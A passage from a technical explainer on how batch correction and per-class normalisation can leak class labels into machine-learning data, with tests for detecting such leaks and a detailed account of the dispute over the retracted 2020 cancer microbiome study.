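4. Repeat this with different parts of the training data, then train a second model to predict the true diagnosis from the pairs of predictions.

A new person's row goes through the same two corrections, and the second model combines the two predictions into a final one. For a numeric target such as age, the method tries evenly spaced values across their range. It produces only predictions, so a team that needs a corrected dataset for other purposes has to use a different method.

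The method never uses a new person's label, so it doesn't leak the target. But it takes the site as an input, so it can still use the site as a shortcut.

Nieto and colleagues tested this on a public benchmark of simulated brain measurements from eight sites. In four of its datasets, the features contain only a site effect related to the target and no real signal, so a method that removes the site effect should score 50%.

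| Dataset with no real signal | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|
| Simple 1 | 76.1% | 54.2% |
| Simple 2 | 75.4% | 52.4% |
| Interaction 1 | 77.5% | 56.2% |
| Interaction 2 | 82.8% | 58.8% |

They say the site effect was successfully removed, but the results show that some of it remained. Each dataset has about 1,000 samples, so chance alone would typically move the accuracy by about 1.6 points. Chance could explain the 52.4%, but hardly the 56.2% and 58.8%.

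In the benchmark's other four datasets, which have a real signal and no site effect, PrettYharmonize stayed within about 1.5 points of the uncorrected model. None of the eight datasets combines a real signal with a site effect, although the method is meant for that situation.

PrettYharmonize achieved its best result on real data when predicting which patients with sepsis would die in hospital. Ten intensive care units contributed almost only survivors, and ten almost only patients who died. The method reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 without correction and 0.80 for the better of the two leaky schemes. When every unit had equal numbers of both outcomes, its AUROC fell to 0.71, slightly below the uncorrected 0.72. In the version published in 2026, Nieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the benefit of harmonisation from that of combining several predictions.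 The method is a legitimate way to avoid using test labels, but it has not yet been shown to separate a real signal from a site effect.

### Before collecting data

The most effective measure is to put the same mix of classes in every batch. In the example with two hospitals, having 50 patients and 50 controls at each would raise the effective sample size from 18 to 50 without adding participants. Subtracting batch means would then leave the class difference intact, and the correction would not need the class labels.

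If patients and controls have to come from different places, a team can often still send all the samples to one laboratory and mix the classes in every run. In imaging studies, the team can scan the same volunteers at every site. This measures the difference between scanners directly, whatever the mix of patients, but it is expensive, and scanners drift over time. Dropouts can unbalance even a good design, so the team should record the batch of every sample.

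### With data already collected

The first step is to count the members of each class in each batch. A batch with only one class adds nothing to the effective sample size. If every batch is like that, no correction method can separate class differences from batch differences, and the team needs new data.

Nygaard and colleagues recommend comparing groups by including the batch in the statistical model instead of correcting the data first. In the bladder cancer simulation by Li and colleagues, this method gave 5.1% false positives and found 98.5% of the real differences. False positives rose to about 8% when the batches differed strongly in scale.

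A prediction model needs more precautions:

- **Estimate the correction from training rows only.** *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, which used scans from 36 sites, found that harmonising before the split inflated performance, especially when the sites were small.
- **Keep the target out of the correction that the final model uses.** Hui and colleagues suggest running the correction both with and without the class to see how much the result depends on it. The run with the class is only a diagnostic.
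- **Consider fitting on healthy controls alone.** *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) recommends this because mixing patients into the fit shrinks the real differences. The team can then apply each site's shift and scale to everyone without knowing their diagnoses. This requires enough controls at every site, and it assumes that the scanner affects patients and controls equally. Fitting on healthy people did not prevent the leak in the ADHD study by Hamdan and colleagues, so the result still needs testing.
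- **Hold out whole batches.** *BERNN* (2024), a study of batch correction with neural networks, keeps all the samples of a batch on the same side of the split to test whether a model works on new batches. The score should also beat a guess based on the batch alone, where such a guess is possible.

Holding out a whole batch also exposes a practical limit of ComBat, which has no shift or scale for a hospital that was not in the data used to fit it. Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from drops* that aligning the known batches to a reference batch does not determine how to correct a new one.

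*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* (2023), a study of blood tests, shows why testing at a new site is more convincing. The researchers could not remove a hospital effect without making their classifiers worse. That result alone could mean either that the correction destroyed a real signal or that the classifiers had relied on the hospital. On 73 new samples from a single centre, the two classifiers had AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.54, barely better than guessing, and training on corrected data raised this only to about 0.63.

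## Testing a pipeline for leaked class identity

Reading the code shows whether a row's class can affect its normalised values, but finding out whether those values reveal the class requires a test on the data. Software that checks code for leakage doesn't replace such tests. For example, the checker in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) leaves out label leakage because detecting it requires knowing what the columns mean.

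The tests range from simple ones that require only the table before and after normalisation to demanding ones that require the trained model and every step that produced it. Most of the examples below use the 1-to-5 rating from earlier, with two equally common classes. A classifier using only the raw rating can reach at most 67.5% accuracy, but per-class standardisation turns the rating's five values into ten, each found in only one class.

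If the class is a grouping such as the hospital, the first two tests should use the hospital as the target to predict, as Fomin did with datasets of prompts. If the prediction succeeds, the rows identify the hospital, which is a fault only if the model isn't supposed to use the hospital.

### Compare the values in each class

One test is to list each column's distinct values in each class and count the rows whose value also occurs in the other class, both before and after normalisation. For the rating, the overlap falls from 100% of rows to 0%, which is enough to show a leak.

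The classes may share no values in a column measured to many decimals, even in the raw data, because no value occurs twice. Counting only values that recur, say at least ten times, avoids mistaking this for a leak. If most values are unique, comparing the most common value in each class can help. For example, a column that was mostly zeros before normalisation might now have −0.5 as its most common value in one class and −0.6 in the other.

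In a table with thousands of columns, a single score per column is easier to read. Wang and colleagues rank columns by *adjusted mutual information*:

AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*C*)} − E[*I*])

Here *I* is the mutual information between column *X* and class *C*, *H* is the uncertainty about each in bits, and E[*I*] is the average mutual information when the labels are shuffled. The adjustment matters for columns with many distinct values. A patient ID has 1 bit of mutual information with the class because every ID occurs once, but its AMI is 0.

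In a large dataset, AMI rises from 0.04 for the raw rating to 0.32 for the normalised rating, and this rise is more informative than either number. A fixed cutoff for AMI would be misleading, because the normalised rating scores only 0.32 even though it identifies the class perfectly. The score stays low because *H*(*X*) also includes the uncertainty about which of the ten values a row has.

Checking one column at a time can't reveal a leak that depends on several columns together, such as two counts and their total. Comparing distinct values also misses leaks in continuous data that come from differences in the shape of the classes' distributions.

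### Train a tree on both versions

A decision tree can look for all these patterns at once:

1. Hold out a third of the rows, the same ones for both versions of the table.
2. Train one tree to predict the class from the raw columns, and another with the same settings from the normalised columns.
3. Compare their accuracy on the held-out rows.

With the rating, accuracy rises from 67.5% to 100%, provided the tree is large enough. Separating ten values whose classes alternate takes nine thresholds, and a tree with only four leaves can't get above 77.5%.

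A higher score after normalisation does not prove there is a leak, because normalisation can also make a real pattern easier to learn. And if the raw columns already predict the class almost perfectly, a leak can be present without raising the score much. In Sharma's benchmark, leaky target encoding added 9.8 points to AUROC on a dataset of survey answers about affairs, but almost nothing on a wine dataset where the AUROC of the clean models was already close to 1.0.

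Statisticians call this kind of comparison a *classifier two-sample test*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use it to check whether two samples come from the same distribution. They label the samples 0 and 1, mix them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, so the accuracy averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-out rows.

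With 100 held-out rows, the standard deviation of accuracy under random guessing is 5 percentage points, so accuracy above about 58% would occur by chance only one time in 20. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for how often the test detects a real difference. By that formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% passes the one-in-20 threshold 26% of the time with 100 held-out rows and 94% of the time with 1,000. Holding out more rows leaves fewer for training, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets.

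**A linear classifier misses this leak.** Per-class normalisation gives every column the same mean in each class, so logistic regression cannot tell the classes apart, as derived earlier. Training a linear classifier is a popular check, but it is useless here. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) proved that such a classifier can be a very good detector when two bell-shaped groups differ only in their means, which is the difference that per-class normalisation removes.

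Tests that compare average ranks can fail too. In one experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a normal distribution with a heavier-tailed one after scaling both samples to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Per-class standardisation does the same to two classes whose distributions differ in shape. The standard rank test, Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney, missed the difference most often. A small neural network did almost as well as the best method, which compares the whole distributions.

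### Shuffle the data before normalising

To separate a leak from a real pattern, the tester shuffles each column among the rows, leaves the class labels in place, then normalises by class and trains the tree. The shuffled columns contain no information about the class beyond chance, so accuracy clearly above chance must come from the processing. The tree still reaches nearly 100% accuracy on the shuffled rating, because the rating's class means differ slightly by chance and the ten values stay distinct.

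Another way to test the pipeline is to replace the data with random numbers, as Nygaard and colleagues did with ComBat. The numbers have to resemble the real column. Random numbers from a normal distribution, with many decimals, leak almost nothing through per-class standardisation, so a pipeline that passes with them could still leak the class if the real column holds whole-number ratings.

An even simpler test gives every row a rating of 3 and normalises it with each class's mean and standard deviation from the real data. The same input then becomes 0 in class A and −0.636 in class B. The dispute over the microbial DNA study includes a similar experiment with a table of zeros.

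The constant shows that the class determines which statistics apply, but it can give a false positive. In the bell-shaped blood pressure example, a constant of 130 becomes 1 for healthy patients and −1 for sick ones, although the normalised real pressures reveal nothing about the class. Recalculating the statistics from the constant column can miss a leak, because both standard deviations are then zero and the software usually outputs the same 0 or missing value for both classes.

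### A leak that shuffling missed

Shuffling can also miss a leak, as Hamdan and colleagues found in their simulation with the two-peaked feature. The confound was binary, and the target was the confound plus random noise. The feature was related to the target only through the confound.

Confound regression had raised R², the share of the target's variance that a decision tree explained, from 0.29 to 0.42. The shuffle test detected no leak. When the researchers shuffled the feature first, R² was 0.00 before confound regression and −0.01 after it, which is slightly worse than always guessing the average.

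Subtracting the group means had caused the leak by moving one group's values into the gap between the other group's two peaks. Shuffling gave both groups the same mixture of values, so their means were nearly equal and subtracting them barely moved the values. Leaks that come from repeated values are much more likely to remain after shuffling, because even a small chance difference between the means can cause them.

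In their 2022 preprint, Hamdan and colleagues used another check that did flag a possible leak. They trained the tree on the part of the feature that the regression predicts from the confound, instead of on the remainder, and it reached an R² of 0.51.

They reasoned that if confound regression had only uncovered a hidden pattern, the part it removed must have been less informative than the original feature. But the removed part scored 0.51 and the original feature 0.29, so they concluded that the confound had leaked.

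The conclusion is right for this simulation, but the check doesn't establish it. As in the bank example, the predicted part consists of the group means, so it carries the same information as the confound, which by itself explains about half of the target's variance. The check would therefore have given about 0.5 whatever the remainder contained. If the two groups had been bell curves that differed only in their means, the remainder would have contained nothing about the group, and the score would have been the same. That score measures how much a model could gain from a perfect class tag. Only the remainder's own score can show whether the remainder contains such a tag.

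The version published in 2023 replaces this check with one that shuffles the feature within each group. This keeps both distributions intact but breaks any link between feature and target inside a group. Hamdan and colleagues again found a rise from 0.29 to 0.42, which can only have come through the confound. Shuffling within groups is harder with several confounds or a continuous one. It also doesn't help when the class is the target, because each class keeps the same values in each column, so any leak from a single column looks the same as before.

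### Permute the labels before normalising

Shuffling the columns tests only the normalisation. Permuting the labels (putting them in random order) and rerunning the whole pipeline tests every step that uses the labels. The normalisation must group the rows by the new labels, and the model must learn and predict those labels. Because the new labels are unrelated to the features, a pipeline with no leak scores at chance on average.

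The order of the steps matters, as the rating example shows:

| Normalisation | Accuracy with true labels | Labels permuted after normalising | Labels permuted before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 67.5% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Per-class | 100% | About 50% | Nearly 100% |

If someone permutes the labels after normalising, the feature values still identify the old classes, not the new labels, so a leaky pipeline scores at chance and appears to have no leak. Permuting at this stage tests the null hypothesis that features and labels are independent, as given in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017). Per-class normalisation can itself make them dependent, so rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the model has found a relationship that existed before normalisation.

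Current advice doesn't always make clear that a permutation test has to rerun the normalisation. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who don't program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining the model if a score looks too high, and expects an AUROC near 0.5 if nothing is wrong. If somebody had already normalised the table by class, it would pass this test despite the leak. *Model validation in machine learning* counts preprocessing as part of the learning procedure that validation has to assess, which would include the normalisation.

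A faster version compares the model's existing predictions with permuted labels, without retraining it. Korkmaz (2026) tested this version on simulated data in *bioLeak*, a software package for finding leakage. When the data contained a real signal, the test flagged 84% of clean pipelines, because it detects any association between predictions and labels. On real data from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples, a careful pipeline had an AUROC of 0.61 and a deliberately leaky one 0.81. The test gave both the same p-value, 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 permutations.

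That limit follows from the formula for the p-value, which is the number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one, plus one, divided by the number of permutations plus one. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), 9 of 57 permuted scores were at least as high as the real one, so the p-value was 10/58, or 0.17. Rerunning a leaky pipeline in full produces permuted scores about as high as the real one, so the p-value is large. The average permuted score is a clearer warning than the p-value, and ten or twenty reruns are enough for it to show a strong leak.

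Even the split into folds can depend on the labels. Many programs *stratify* the folds, giving each a similar mix of classes. In one dataset in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, permuting the labels but keeping the original folds gave an average score of 0.471, where chance is 0.5. Making new folds for each permutation raised the average to 0.499.

Permuting labels misses the same leaks as shuffling columns. In the blood protein example, where 10% of the sick patients had extreme values, permuting the labels spreads those patients over both classes, so the class means become nearly equal and the leak almost disappears.

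### Round the normalised values

A model that relies on tiny differences between classes should fail when rounding removes those differences. The test is to round the normalised values to three decimals, then two, one and none, and retrain the tree each time.

The class-normalised rating still gives 100% accuracy when rounded to one decimal, because its ten values remain distinct. Rounding to whole numbers makes several values from different classes equal, and the best possible accuracy drops to 55%. With pooled normalisation, the rating gives 67.5% at every level of rounding. The gene variant found in 500 of 1,000 rows in one class and 501 of 1,000 in the other stops revealing the class earlier, at two decimals, because 1.000 and 0.998 both become 1.00.

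A sudden collapse in accuracy after rounding is suspicious, but a real signal can also depend on fine detail. A leak can survive rounding too. In the blood protein example, most sick patients lie between −0.51 and −0.16, and rounding to one decimal lowers the best possible accuracy only from 95% to about 94%.

The rounding has to come after normalisation. Rounding the raw values creates repeated values, and in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations this alone caused a large leak.

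### Change the statistics for held-out rows

The tests so far show whether the data contains leaked class information, but not whether a particular trained model uses it. To test that, one can keep the model fixed and change how the held-out rows are normalised.

One option is to normalise with pooled statistics, which don't require labels. The tree that was perfect on per-class ratings then falls to 67.5%. It had learned only the leak, even though 67.5% happens to be the best possible accuracy on the raw ratings. The pooled standard deviation is slightly larger than those of the classes because it includes the gap between their means. Dividing by it pulls every value towards zero, which moves ratings of 4 and 5 closer to class B's values and lower ratings closer to class A's. A respectable score after switching to pooled statistics is therefore not evidence that the model learned a real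 pattern.

A drop in performance also has more than one explanation. Nieto and colleagues tried to detect dementia or mild cognitive impairment from brain scans from two sites, one with 100 patients and 10 controls and the other with the reverse. The AUROC was 0.81 without any correction for site, 0.84 when the correction used the diagnoses of the people in the test set, and 0.64 when the whole pipeline ignored diagnosis while correcting. Most of the drop from 0.84 to 0.64 therefore came from removing information that the uncorrected scans contained, rather than from removing a leak.

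A more specific test is to normalise each held-out row once with each class's statistics:

1. Take a held-out row's raw values and normalise them as if the row belonged to class A.
2. Normalise the same raw values as if it belonged to class B.
3. Compare the model's two predictions.

A rating of 4 becomes 0.913 when normalised with class A's statistics, and the tree predicts A. The same rating becomes 0.273 with class B's statistics, and the prediction changes to B. For every rating, the tree predicts the class whose statistics were used. If a model does this for nearly all rows, it is using the class tag.

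All the columns have to change together, because a model that can find the leaked class identity in twenty columns may ignore a change in one. Some predictions may change only because the inputs are different, so the test should measure how often the prediction matches the class whose statistics were used, in both versions of the row. A negative result applies only to the model tested, since logistic regression would usually pass on data that a decision tree can classify perfectly.

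### Baselines and uncertainty

When the classes differ in size, chance accuracy is above 50%, because a classifier can always guess the larger class. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that a random forest may do this, and so measures the error in each class separately. Chance is 50% for the average of the two class accuracies and 0.5 for the AUROC, whatever the class sizes.

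When a grouping correlates with the target, the score from the grouping alone is another baseline. In the dementia experiment, guessing from the site would give an AUROC of 0.91, higher than any of the three results. Features predicted from a confound can also provide a baseline. In the ADHD study in Hamdan and colleagues' preprint, features predicted from the depression score alone reached 0.84.

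A small difference in AUROC between two pipelines may be noise. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compared pairs of clean pipelines that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. For random forests, the AUROC typically varied by about 0.003 between seeds, so a smaller difference is weak evidence of a leak.

Comparing two pipelines on the same splits removes much of the remaining noise. Korkmaz repeats the comparison with new splits and looks at the sign of each difference. If the leak had no effect, positive and negative differences would be equally likely, and five positive differences out of five would occur one time in 32. He recommends at least 20 repeats. In the ovarian cancer data, the leaky pipeline scored higher in all 20, by 0.18 on average.

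Repeats on one dataset reuse the same people, so they show only that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split. Several rows from one person also don't count as separate evidence. *Model validation in machine learning* gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 independent cases if the model will be used on new people.

### Testing many columns

Testing 1,000 harmless columns at the 5% level produces about 50 false alarms. Sharma used Holm's correction to limit false alarms when testing five kinds of leakage. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

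Testing each column separately also misses leaks that are weak in every column. *bioLeak* scores each column by how far its AUROC is from 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags scores of at least 0.9. Korkmaz planted a noisy copy of the outcome in the ovarian cancer data. It scored only 0.54, so it was not flagged. A joint scan of all the columns did flag the data, with a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the clean data.

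Neither scan suits per-class normalisation. The normalised rating has an AUROC of 0.575, which gives it a score of 0.15 even though it identifies every row's class. The joint scan uses a linear model, so it has the blind spot described earlier. A random forest trained on all the columns is a better choice. If it detects the class, retraining it on half the columns at a time helps locate the source, though several columns may each contain the tag.

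### What each result supports

Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitely rule out a leak, so a pass in the table below is weaker evidence than a failure.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Recurring values overlap between classes before normalisation but not after | The column gives the class away by itself |
| A tree predicts the class better after normalisation | Either a leak or a real pattern that became easier to learn |
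| A linear classifier scores at chance | Nothing about whether there is a leak |
| Accuracy is above chance after shuffling columns or permuting labels before normalisation | The processing puts class information into the data |
| Accuracy is at chance in the same test | A leak from repeated values is unlikely, but one from differently shaped distributions is still possible |
| Accuracy is at chance when labels are permuted after normalisation | Nothing about whether normalisation leaks the class |
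| A constant input gives different outputs in each class | The class determines the statistics, but the real values may not reveal it |
| Accuracy collapses when the normalised values are rounded | The model probably relies on small differences created by processing |
| Predictions follow whichever class's statistics are used | This model uses the class tag |

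## Interpreting a positive test: the cancer microbiome dispute

A test can show that normalised values reveal the class without showing where the information came from. Researchers have argued over this since a 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that microbial DNA could identify almost any cancer. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, but it is still unclear how much of the reported accuracy came from the normalisation.

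In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for microbes in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, normal tissue and blood. The archive was made for studying human genes, but sequencing machines also read the DNA of any microbes in a sample. The team took the reads (short pieces of sequence) that had not matched the human genome, compared them with about 60,000 microbial genomes and counted the matches for each genus. After quality checks, their table covered 17,625 samples and 1,993 genera.

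They then trained boosted decision trees to tell each cancer type from all the others. They reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of the 33 cancer types, and most models were 95% to 100% accurate, according to *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), which later challenged the study. Other models separated tumours from normal tissue, or identified the cancer from a blood sample.

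### The two steps of Voom-SNM

The samples came from many hospitals and sequencing centres, and the counts differed strongly between them. The team therefore normalised the counts in two steps before training.

**Voom** converts each count to a logarithm of counts per million:

log₂ [ (count + 0.5) / (total + 1) × 1,000,000 ]

The total is the number of microbial reads in the sample. Voom adds 0.5 to the count because zero has no logarithm. A count of zero therefore becomes a number that depends on the total, such as 5.64 in a sample with 10,000 microbial reads and 2.32 in one with 100,000. For some versions of the table, including the most strictly decontaminated one, the team also gave all samples the same overall distribution of values, which reduces these differences.

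**SNM** (supervised normalisation of microarrays) then estimates the effects of two lists of variables. It subtracts the effects of one list and tries to preserve those of the other. Poore and colleagues gave it these variables:

| Variable | Categories | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sample type, such as primary tumour, normal tissue or blood | 7 | Preserve |
| Sequencing centre | 8 | Remove |
| Hospital or other source of the tissue | 191 | Remove |
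| Sequencing platform | 6 | Remove |
| DNA or RNA sequencing | 2 | Remove |
| Preservation in formalin and paraffin | 2 | Remove |

Cancer type is on neither list. Poore and colleagues say they could not include it because some cancer types had been sequenced at only one centre. But the models that separated tumours from normal tissue were trained to predict the preserved variable.

### Tags in columns of zeros

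Suspicion began with the microbes that the models relied on. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reported that the model for adrenal cancer relied mainly on *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect crustaceans. Its importance score was 9,431, almost ten times that of the next feature. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from the genus, and that sample had two. Yet the samples with zero reads did not all have the same value in the normalised table.

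Poore's team responded that the difference for adrenal cancer, about 0.006, was not significant. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer answered that the learning algorithm doesn't need large differences, which is true of decision trees.

Another of their objections is weaker. In the most strictly decontaminated data, only five of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than always guessing the larger class. But adrenal cancer, for example, accounts for 79 of about 18,000 samples, so always guessing "another cancer" is right 99.6% of the time, and a model could find most of the adrenal cancers while hardly improving on that accuracy.

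Gihawi and colleagues then found that 71 of the 79 adrenal cancer samples had exactly the same normalised value for *Hepandensovirus*, 3.078874655, although all 79 had zero reads. Only 77 other samples in the whole table had that value or a lower one. A single cutoff on this column therefore finds 90% of the adrenal cancers and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples. Because adrenal cancer is so rare, about half of the flagged samples would not be adrenal cancer.

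They found similar tags in other genera. All 906 head and neck cancer samples, which included tumours, blood and normal tissue, had zero reads of *Mulikevirus*. After normalisation, the 70 normal tissue samples had lower values than the tumours, and 38 of the normal samples shared the value 3.07584214.

To find out how far such tags could carry a classifier, Gihawi and colleagues looked for a part of the table in which every raw count was zero:

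1. They kept only genera found in fewer than 50 samples, then dropped every sample with a read from any of them. This left 16,567 samples and 170 genera, with nothing but zeros.
2. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding values from the most strictly decontaminated version of the normalised table, which included 66 of the genera.
3. They kept the 12,803 primary tumours and ran the original study's code on them, training one model for each of 32 cancer types.

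The models recognised a median of 94% of the samples of their own cancer type (sensitivity) and correctly rejected a median of 90% of the others (specificity). Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published models by AUROC. Before normalisation, no classifier could have used these 66 columns to do better than guessing.

### Misclassified human DNA

Gihawi and colleagues also found that the counts themselves were wrong, because many of the supposedly non-human reads were human. The original study had compared the reads with a database that left out the human genome but included unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contained human DNA by mistake. The study counted human reads that matched this DNA as bacterial. In 156 bladder cancer samples, the original table had an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while the reanalysis found an average of 36.

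A column labelled *Streptococcus* that mostly counts human DNA is mislabelled, but this isn't leakage, because a wrong name gives a model no information about which cancer a sample came from. However, if human DNA passes the filter more often at some hospitals than at others, the column can reveal which batch a sample came from, even before normalisation.

### The original team's reply

Sepich-Poore (the Poore of the 2020 paper), McDonald and colleagues defended the original conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They reported that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequences, and that removing all the affected genera left the models about as accurate as before. They attributed the drop in read counts mainly to a newer, more complete human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020.

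They pointed out that the normalisation method, Voom-SNM, never received the cancer type. They also compared models trained on raw and normalised data within each of seven sequencing centres. The AUROCs were equivalent in every comparison, and the two kinds of model relied on significantly similar genera.

This is good evidence that the raw counts within a centre contain information about the cancer type, but much weaker evidence that the published models were free of a leak. Those models used samples from all the centres together, so the adjustment for the centre could have helped them tell cancers apart. Within one centre, the adjustment is the same for every sample, so the comparison cannot detect this suspected leak.

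Sepich-Poore and colleagues also permuted the labels and shuffled the samples, and the models got worse on both raw and normalised data. But they appear to have done this after normalising the data, and a test done then can't detect a leak from the normalisation.

In another check in the 2020 paper, the team split the raw counts into two halves, normalised each half separately, and tested the models from each half on the other. Performance was similar. An exact value such as 3.078874655 would probably not recur in a separately normalised half, so this result is some evidence that the models didn't depend on exact values. It doesn't rule out that they depended on broader shifts, because both halves came from the same centres and hospitals.

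### How an empty column can legitimately predict the class

In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025) questioned whether tags imply leakage. Both also co-wrote the 2024 defence. Their argument uses the *centred log-ratio*, a common transformation for microbial data. It replaces zeros with a small constant, divides each value in a sample by the geometric mean of all the sample's values, then takes the logarithm. The transformation uses no labels or other samples, so it can't leak the class.

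They simulated 50 positive and 50 negative samples. The positive samples contained 30 microbes and the negative ones 20, and a 31st column was zero for everyone. Because the negative samples had more zeros, their geometric mean was lower, typically 0.0009 compared with 0.018. With a constant of 0.000001, the empty column became

- ln(0.000001 / 0.018) = −9.8 in a typical positive sample
- ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) = −6.8 in a typical negative sample

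The two groups did not overlap, so the empty column predicted the class perfectly. The column contained a summary of the other 30 columns.

The same thing happened in real data from 40 pregnancies. A bacterium found in only one woman's sample became associated with premature birth after the transformation, because overall microbial diversity differed between the premature and full-term groups.

Austin and Korem then applied the centred log-ratio to the raw counts for the four genera that Gihawi and colleagues had used as examples.

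| Genus | Comparison | Raw data | After Voom-SNM | After the centred log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hepandensovirus* | Adrenal cancer and other tumours | Reads in one sample only | 71 of 79 adrenal samples share one value | Groups differ |
| *Thiorhodospira* | Tumours and normal tissue in one kidney cancer | One read each in 7 of 92 samples | Groups hardly overlap | Groups differ |
| *Nitrospira* | One type of lung cancer and other tumours | Groups already differ | Higher in the lung cancer | Groups differ |
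| *Mulikevirus* | Head and neck tumours and normal tissue | All zero | Normal tissue lower | No similar difference |

They reproduced an association in three of the four cases, but only two of those support their explanation. For *Nitrospira*, they found a clear difference in the raw data, where Gihawi and colleagues had reported none. That example is therefore poor evidence for either side.

The centred log-ratio also doesn't fully explain the *Hepandensovirus* pattern. It gives each sample a value based on that sample's own geometric mean, so 71 samples would almost never agree to nine decimal places. A value shared by most adrenal cancer samples and few others looks more like the result of adjusting a whole group.

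Austin and Korem also object to calling the experiment with 12,803 tumours "information-free", because the models were given normalised values rather than the zeros, and those values could have taken up information from the rest of each sample. They conclude that Gihawi and colleagues did not prove leakage, but add that they themselves have not shown its absence and do not vouch for the original pipeline.

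Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the paper by Gihawi and colleagues, responded the same day. In *Reply to Austin and Korem*, Salzberg (2025) calls their argument a straw man. He writes that the original critique described two major errors and never called the study invalid merely because sparse columns became associated with cancer after batch correction.

He is right that the misclassified human DNA is a separate problem, which Austin and Korem explicitly left aside. But his own paper said that "either of these two errors suffices to invalidate the conclusions", and the evidence for the normalisation error was that empty columns had come to predict the cancer type. Austin and Korem's objection to that evidence is fair.

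### Judging the whole row

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gihawi and colleagues showed that individual columns gained information about the class, but Austin and Korem showed that a column can gain that information from other columns in the same row. Whether there was a leak depends on whether the row as a whole gained information about the class from outside the row.

The data-processing inequality implies that a transformation that uses only a row's own measurements can't make the whole row more informative about the class. In Austin and Korem's simulation, counting the microbes in a sample was already enough to tell the groups apart. The transformation copied that information into the empty column, so a model that uses that column has learned something real about the sample. But this doesn't show that the microbe the column is named after has anything to do with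 the disease.

Voom's formula works the same way, because it uses only a sample's own counts. But SNM also uses the centre, the hospital and the other variables in the list. These are not microbial measurements, so after SNM a row can contain more information about the cancer type than its counts did.

The high accuracy in the experiment with the 66 empty columns could come from the thousand or more other genera in the original table, from the centre and hospital, or from both. Separating these sources requires more than this experiment: whole rows must be compared before and after normalisation, across all the centres.

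### From sequencing centre to cancer type

A small example shows how SNM could add the missing information. Suppose a genus has a value of 2 in one sample and 0 in all the others. The centre that sequenced that one sample handled 1,000 samples, so its mean is 0.002. Subtracting this mean turns the centre's other 999 zeros into −0.002. Zeros from all other centres stay at 0, so the column now separates this centre's samples from the rest.

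In TCGA, knowing the centre narrows down the cancer type considerably. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten cancer types, including adrenal cancer, came only from the centre at the University of North Carolina, while the centre at Washington University handled just four. A tag for the North Carolina centre can't distinguish those ten cancers from one another, but the adjustments for 191 hospitals could narrow the choice further. This is the problem of unbalanced batches again, and it can arise even when the method isn't given the cancer type.

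Sepich-Poore and colleagues accept that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about the cancer type. They consider the practical effect minimal because raw and normalised data performed equally well within centres. That comparison tests the hospital adjustment, since one centre received samples from many hospitals, but it does not test the centre adjustment, for the reason given above. Even for the hospital adjustment, a leak could raise the AUROC only slightly wherever the raw data already gave a value close to 1.

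For the models that separated tumours from normal tissue, however, SNM did receive the labels they were trained to predict. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), a blog post, simulates this situation with 200 samples in four batches and no real difference between two made-up conditions. SNM added no visible signal when the conditions were spread evenly over the batches, but the samples clustered by condition after SNM when two batches held only condition A and the other two held mostly condition B. The post also shows that sample type was strongly associated with several hospitals in TCGA.

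*Mulikevirus* fits this explanation best. Its raw counts were all zero, and the centred log-ratio did not reproduce the pattern. The normal tissue came from the same group of patients as the tumours, so differences between hospitals don't readily explain the separation between them. Sample type, the variable SNM was supposed to preserve, is therefore a likely source. But Sepich-Poore and colleagues found equivalent AUROCs for raw and normalised data in these comparisons too. Their test is fairer here, because a false difference between tumours and normal tissue could persist within a single centre.

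The post also tests whether any cancer signal remains in the raw counts. After microbes also found in normal tissue were removed, a model choosing among 16 cancer types was right 6.1% of the time, about what random guessing would give. This result is unreliable because the posted code appears to compare the predictions, which the software returns fold by fold, with the labels in their original order. This mismatch would produce chance accuracy on any data.

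### The retraction and later studies

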